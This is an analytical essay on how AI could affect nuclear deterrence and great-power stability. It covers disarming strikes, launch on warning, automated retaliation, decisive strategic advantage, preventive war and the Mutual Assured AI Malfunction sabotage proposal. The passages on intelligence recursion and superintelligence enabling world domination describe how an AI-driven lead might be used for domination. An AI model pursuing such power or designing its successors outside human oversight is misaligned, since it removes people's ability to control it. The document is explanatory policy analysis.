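Defenders have many cheap ways to make an attack harder. If the launchers in the earlier example drove twice as fast, an attacker would have to search four times the area. A state can also spread its launchers over more bases, cover roads with netting or play recorded submarine noise underwater. Decoys force the attacker to either hit everything or risk missing a real weapon. If the state hides its 100 launchers among 400 decoys, an attacker that can't tell them apart needs weapons for 500 targets. If the attacker uses software to tell them apart, and the software mistakes 2% of the real launchers for decoys, two launchers survive on average, even if every shot hits.

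Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, made the fullest case for the defender in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Lin's (2025) review of the same title, Geist argues that more sensors do not solve the attacker's problem, because some of their information may be false and the attacker needs a theory of what to ignore. He also argues that the defender knows its own forces better and can test its deceptions against them. Geist thinks AI would be especially useful for designing them. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already claimed that "technologies of misdirection are winning".

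Geist's other argument is that combining so much data could take any computer too long. It has the same weakness here as in conventional war, because approximate answers may be enough, as Lin points out. But an approximate answer is much less useful in a search for nuclear weapons than in most other searches.

A better argument for deterrence is that an attacker can test one missile or follow one submarine, but can't practise destroying an entire arsenal while the enemy reacts. Fearon doubts that AI could estimate the chance of success when thousands of untested steps all have to work. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, imagined someone telling an American president that AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust the claim enough to risk American cities.

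Attempts to cut a government's communications with its nuclear forces face the same problem. Hackers can practise on a copy of the network, but the copy is only as accurate as their knowledge of the original. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and states can keep important systems off the internet. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed. Winter-Levy still considers cyber attack the most uncertain part of the problem, because a delay of even a few minutes could help an attacker. He recorded the interview in November 2025, and AI has become much better at finding software flaws since then.

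The defender can respond only to a threat it knows about. It could watch thousands of new satellites or interceptors being built for years before they were ready, but it might not detect better software for analysing existing satellite images. A sudden improvement in that software could leave the defender vulnerable without its knowledge. But the attacker would still need working missiles, up-to-date plans and a leader willing to trust an untested system.

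### Whether AI could make a disarming attack affordable

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, not physics, has prevented a disarming attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defending side goes bankrupt first. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then put radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit faster than its rival could add missiles and decoys.

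The argument usefully challenges the assumption that defenders can always keep up. But a tenfold saving would only cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale makes the interceptor cheaper than the missile by supposing a price of $100,000, which requires a hundredfold saving.

Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies also suggest that large savings will be difficult. Research and administration account for roughly 50% to 70% of their spending, so if AI did all that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from production and parts, which he also expects to become cheaper. Many of the defender's countermeasures, such as netting and decoy trucks, are already cheap.

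### How fear of attack can make accidents more likely

Fear of a disarming attack can be dangerous even if such an attack is impossible. A state that expects only five of its 100 launchers to survive may decide to fire all 100 as soon as its sensors report an attack. This policy, called launch on warning, can restore deterrence because the enemy's missiles would hit empty launchers. But leaders would have only minutes to distinguish an attack from a false alarm like the one Petrov faced.

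Whether launch on warning makes a state safer depends on how vulnerable its weapons are to a surprise attack. Suppose a state with exposed weapons faces a 0.5% chance of such an attack each year, and launch on warning reduces that to 0.1%. Its sensors give a serious false alarm once every 20 years, and its leaders act on one in 50 of them, so the policy adds a 0.1% annual chance of accidental war. The total risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%. A state with safe submarines might face only a 0.01% chance of a surprise attack. With the same risk of accidental war, launch on warning would raise its total risk about tenfold, to at least 0.1%. If its rival adopted the same policy, the rival's false alarms would add to the danger.

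An accidental launch under a launch-on-warning policy would probably be deadlier than a single unauthorised launch, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its weapons has a reason to fire most of them.

A government can delegate authority to junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital. An enemy then can't prevent retaliation by killing or isolating the country's leaders. But a commander who loses contact because of a broken cable may wrongly believe that the capital has been destroyed.

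The best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. According to most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the military leadership. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to officers on duty, and rockets would radio the launch order to missile crews. Horowitz says experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was fully deployed, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow did deploy it.

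Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. This is an advantage over launch on warning. But Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could have done little to deter the United States. Perimeter also created the danger that a natural disaster or sensor failure would look like an attack while communications were down. If the duty officers were removed, no one would be left who might notice the error.

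In 2019, the Americans Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system for automatic retaliation, arguing that faster weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that such systems are attractive because they can guarantee retaliation after an attack on the command network. For a country whose submarines are likely to survive, however, such a system adds little deterrence and carries a significant risk of malfunction.

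A government could also use automation to make an aggressive threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. For a randomly chosen group, the threat was backed by an automated launch system. Members of the public in this group were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. Politicians in this group were nine points more likely to support backing down, but did not find the threat more believable on average. If the politicians were split into two groups of about 50, a simple nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that it was not bluffing about having such a system.

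### Large and small arsenals

The deterrent stalemate looks strong between the United States and Russia. Each has many nuclear weapons of several kinds, and an attacker would have to find or stop nearly all of them within minutes. Larger arsenals make this harder. If an attacker destroyed 95% of 300 launchers, 15 would survive. China is expanding its arsenal, from roughly 600 warheads today to about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so none of the three countries now faces a legal limit on expanding its arsenal. Growth that makes China safer may also frighten India, and India's response may frighten Pakistan.

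A small arsenal is much easier to destroy completely. If a state has only 20 launchers and an attacker destroys each with 95% probability, the chance that none survives is 36%, compared with 0.6% for 100 launchers. If missile defence also stops 80% of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers, the chance that the state with 20 launchers gets nothing through rises to 82%. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. An enemy with an even chance of finding any given submarine would have an even chance of finding Britain's whole deployed force, but only a 0.4% chance of finding eight American submarines. Britain, unlike North Korea, is also protected by an alliance with the United States.

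Even a small arsenal can deter an enemy that isn't willing to lose a single city. North Korea can also deter attack by threatening to bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. But its government has more reason than America's or Russia's to fear a disarming attack, and therefore to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation. AI could make such a country more likely to start a nuclear war by accident long before anyone could be confident of destroying all its weapons.

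## What happens if one power gains a large lead

Both kinds of stalemate could break down if AI sped up research and manufacturing so much that one country's forces far surpassed everyone else's. Such an extreme lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". People most often expect it to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Even the prospect of such a lead could be dangerous, because a government that expects to fall hopelessly behind may fight while it still can.

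### Why a declining state may prefer war now

In his 1995 article, Fearon traced preventive wars, which states start because they expect a rival to grow stronger, to a commitment problem. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that bargaining can fail for this reason even when each side knows everything about the other, so better intelligence doesn't solve the problem.

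In the earlier example, states A and B dispute territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.15. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but its chances will fall as B pulls ahead in AI. Fighting now would settle the dispute for good. If A waits, it will have to accept a share equal to its later chance of winning.

| How far B pulls ahead | A's later chance of winning | Share A loses by waiting | Value to A of fighting now | Value to A of waiting | A's better choice |
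|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long way | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.30 | Fight |
| A little | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.50 | Wait |

A fights when it would lose more by waiting than the 0.15 that each side loses by fighting. War now is bad for B too, which can expect only 0.40 − 0.15, or 0.25, from it. If B could bind itself to leave A half the territory forever, A would get 0.50 instead of 0.45, and B would get 0.50 instead of 0.25. But once B has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.70 − 0.15, or 0.55, to B. A can foresee that B would then demand more than half.

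B could instead compensate A in advance by letting it have the whole territory until the balance shifts. If that period accounts for a third of the territory's total value, A gets about 0.53 (a third of 1 plus two-thirds of 0.30) and does not fight. If the shift comes so soon that the period accounts for only a tenth, A gets 0.37 and fights. So a lead that AI produced within months would be more dangerous than an equally large one that took decades.

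Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive. If the damage to A from war would exceed 0.60, A would not fight even to avoid losing everything. But a government might believe that a limited attack carried only a small risk of nuclear war, and accept that risk to avoid domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as one way a race to AGI could kill at least 100 million people.

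### Preventive attacks that governments considered

History gives some support to this reasoning, but governments have also held back. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of Germany's general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Russia then began an army expansion due to finish in 1917, and Germany's generals expected to lose their advantage. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to Germany's decisions in July 1914.

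The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and some American officials wanted to use force before the Soviet Union built an arsenal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. Its main strategy paper that year had already rejected preventive war, partly because bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

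Declassified records show that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson described in a 2000 study. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, after border clashes with China, and asked American officials how they would react, but it did not attack.

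States have carried out preventive attacks on weaker opponents. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. This pattern is consistent with the model, in which the prospect of heavy losses in war discourages preventive attacks. But the United States did not attack China in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons either. Political consequences and doubts about how much a Chinese bomb would matter seem to have restrained American officials more than the prospect of heavy losses did.

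These cases are only partly reassuring about AI. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese bomb because the United States would still have a far larger arsenal. A government that expected its weapons to become useless against a rival with superintelligence would have much more to lose by waiting.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. The clearest sign of such a bid would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Governments that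 expected sabotage would avoid such projects and have a reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to attack a rival's project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The threat can only work if a rival can detect a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites, and that rivals who see a project may still not know how dangerous its AI would be. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, and that inspections could give earlier warning. Neither side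 has direct evidence, since nobody has observed a full recursion. The recursion would also have to be slow enough for rivals to respond, though a very slow one might never produce a decisive lead.

Critics also object that the victim of sabotage may be unable to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since sabotage can make a project fail regardless of who carried it out. That is true of the delay, but they also want states to begin with mild interventions that communicate growing alarm, and such a message is useful only if the victim knows who sent it. A government that blamed the wrong country might also retaliate against it.

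Sabotage will avoid starting a war only if the victim shows restraint. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, and point out that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller danger than the war that sabotage could start. Its threats of sabotage would then not be credible, and the United States could continue developing its AI.

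Sabotage may also be too mild a punishment to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, the project is worth 20 − 10, or 10, on average, and the government goes ahead. At 95%, it is worth 5 − 10, or −5, and the government stops. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would also be expensive. If protection raised the cost to 25, the project would be worth 20 − 25, or −5, even at the 80% rate, and the government would stop. But if protection also cut the success rate of sabotage to 70%, the project would be worth 30 − 25, or 5, and the government would go ahead.

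Critics also object that MAIM has no clear line equivalent to a missile launch. A developer can enlarge its project a little at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and concludes that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is a clear enough line and that some ambiguity is useful. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyber attack, although the United States has never said exactly what would bring a military response. This is weak evidence, because a rival has little reason to attack the grid in peacetime, whereas racing for a lead in AI has obvious benefits even then.

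Critics of MAIM warn that a state might attack because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They are right that governments might attack in a panic even without MAIM, and their proposals for regular talks, agreed limits and inspections could make this less likely. But a state that has prepared to sabotage its rivals and announced that it will do so may act sooner on a false report.

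In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

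The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. That is about two dangerous confrontations for every three cases in which MAIM works as intended. A refusal need not mean war, and the figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that trying to prevent a decisive lead could itself be a major source of risk.

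Israel's 1981 preventive attack on Iraq seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Sabotaging AI projects could similarly push development into secret, better-protected sites, which would make it harder for rivals to monitor and agreements harder to verify. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but weak protection also makes a model easier to steal.

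### Whether a lead would last

A decisive advantage requires a large gap between rivals, not just very capable AI, but the gap between the best AI models is small. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by about four months. A trailing rival might close the gap by stealing a model.

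These estimates compare released models, so they can miss progress that a developer has not made public. A short delay could also matter more in the future if progress speeds up. If AI doubled in capability every year, a rival four months behind would have systems about 79% as capable as the leader's. If AI-led research cut the doubling time to one month, the rival's systems would be only one-sixteenth as capable. Nobody knows whether progress could accelerate that much.

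A country that has a model also needs enough chips to use it on a large scale. If it has the same model as its rival but a tenth of the chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and on letting Chinese customers rent them in overseas data centres. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate needs independent support. But the gap in chips may well last longer than the gap in models.

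A country that leads in chips and models still has to turn that lead into a lead in weapons. AI can speed up some research. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos say it helped find nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken scientists more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But building a weapon can still take many years. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If a new weapon needs four years of research and six years of building and testing, making the research ten times faster reduces the total from ten years to 6.4. To reduce it much further, AI would have to speed up building and testing as well.

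The country with the best models may also be slow to use them. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use its most powerful models for many important defence tasks, whereas Chinese AI companies worked closely with China's armed forces. The American campaign against Iran the following year suggests that this ability has improved somewhat, at least for planning strikes.

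Chips and factories spread slowly, which can help the leader as well as hold it back. A rival that obtained the plans for a superior drone might need years to build enough factories to match the leader's output. A long lead in conventional weapons is therefore more plausible than the short lag between rivals' AI models suggests. Sudden world domination is much less plausible, because the leader would also need time to build the weapons, and its rivals would be watching.

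### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

A large lead would not be decisive against a nuclear power unless the leader could stop nearly all of that power's weapons from reaching their targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might make this possible by inventing new weapons faster than anyone could respond. But Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable an entire arsenal before its owner noticed, and that a nearly successful attempt could leave dozens of warheads intact. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) likewise says that a decisive advantage would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

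The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, is a useful comparison. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June and kept control of eastern Europe. The United States broke the blockade by flying in supplies and did not use its bombs, partly because 50 were too few to defeat the Soviet army quickly. A much larger lead might have achieved more, but the monopoly did not bring the United States close to world domination.

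A lead could still be decisive against countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. If a nuclear power's leaders doubt they could retaliate, they may consider a preventive attack even though the lead they fear is technically impossible.

### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would not use its strength to destroy them, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. They say a government could make its promises more believable by ensuring that it would lose something if it broke them, or by removing some of its own options altogether.

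Public promises are the simplest approach, since breaking them damages a government's reputation. But suppose the government counts that damage as a loss of 10. It will keep its promise while it could gain only 5 by attacking, and break it once a decisive advantage raises that gain to 100. An aggressive government has reason to act peacefully until then, so rivals can learn little from its good behaviour today. Rivals also know that leaders change. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A promise on those terms is of little use to China after Trump leaves office.

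Stronger commitments would limit what a future government could do. For example, Delaney mentions that the rules governing an AI model's behaviour could forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a replacement without the same restrictions. Rivals would need a way to check that these rules existed and worked, and the United States might not want to limit itself so strictly.

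Patell and Guest argue that restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing, because rivals are uncertain about several things. In the earlier example, suppose A would lose its whole 0.60 if B gained a decisive advantage and used it against A. If A gives a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that B would get it, and a 50% chance that B would use it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. A therefore waits, because its expected loss from waiting is 0.075, half of what it would lose by going to war.

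If A later became certain that B would gain the advantage, its expected loss from staying at peace would rise to 0.30, more than the 0.15 it would lose by fighting, so it would fight. If reassurance then cut the chance of B using the advantage from 50% to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 0.12 and A would again prefer peace. B's promises need to hold only until A catches up or finds another way to protect itself. Reassurance can therefore prevent a war even though it can't remove the commitment problem.

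*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND researcher Mazarr, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, focuses on making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would be less worthwhile. This conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. A rival might be reassured that a better-protected United States didn't need to strike first, or might see the extra protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

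### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these dangers but have not agreed to limit any lead. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said their new dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne gives only his account of the agreement, and he did not define a major operation or say how each side would check the other's compliance.

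Human involvement could reduce the risk of accidental war, but not of preventive war, which leaders would choose deliberately. In the same interview, Bessent called for American companies to keep their technological lead. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China can reasonably conclude that the United States wants to avoid accidents while staying as far ahead as possible.

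### Whether a one-sided victory would be bloodless

A rival that saw it had no chance might give in without a fight. But a country can be certain to win and still suffer heavy losses. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes failure very unlikely, from an overwhelming one, which also lets the winner avoid nearly all harm. The United States could have a decisive advantage over China and still lose cities to a few surviving Chinese missiles.

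Even an overwhelming military advantage protects only the side that has it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. Their better weapons did not make the battle less deadly, because the Sudanese army kept attacking.

Most of the killing can also come after a quick victory. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president gave in after the Germans threatened to bomb Prague, and German troops occupied the city without a battle. Over the next six years the Nazis murdered nearly 80,000 Jews from Bohemia and Moravia. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but the insurgency and civil war that followed helped bring documented civilian deaths above 100,000 by the end of 2011. How many people die after a one-sided victory depends on what the winner wants and whether it can govern, and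 a lead in AI doesn't guarantee that the winner will have good aims or be able to govern.

The time before a victory may be even more dangerous, because rivals can still act. Suppose a power that pursues a decisive lead has a 90% chance of winning without any deaths and a 10% chance of provoking a preventive war that kills ten million people. The expected toll is one million deaths, even though the most likely outcome is no deaths.
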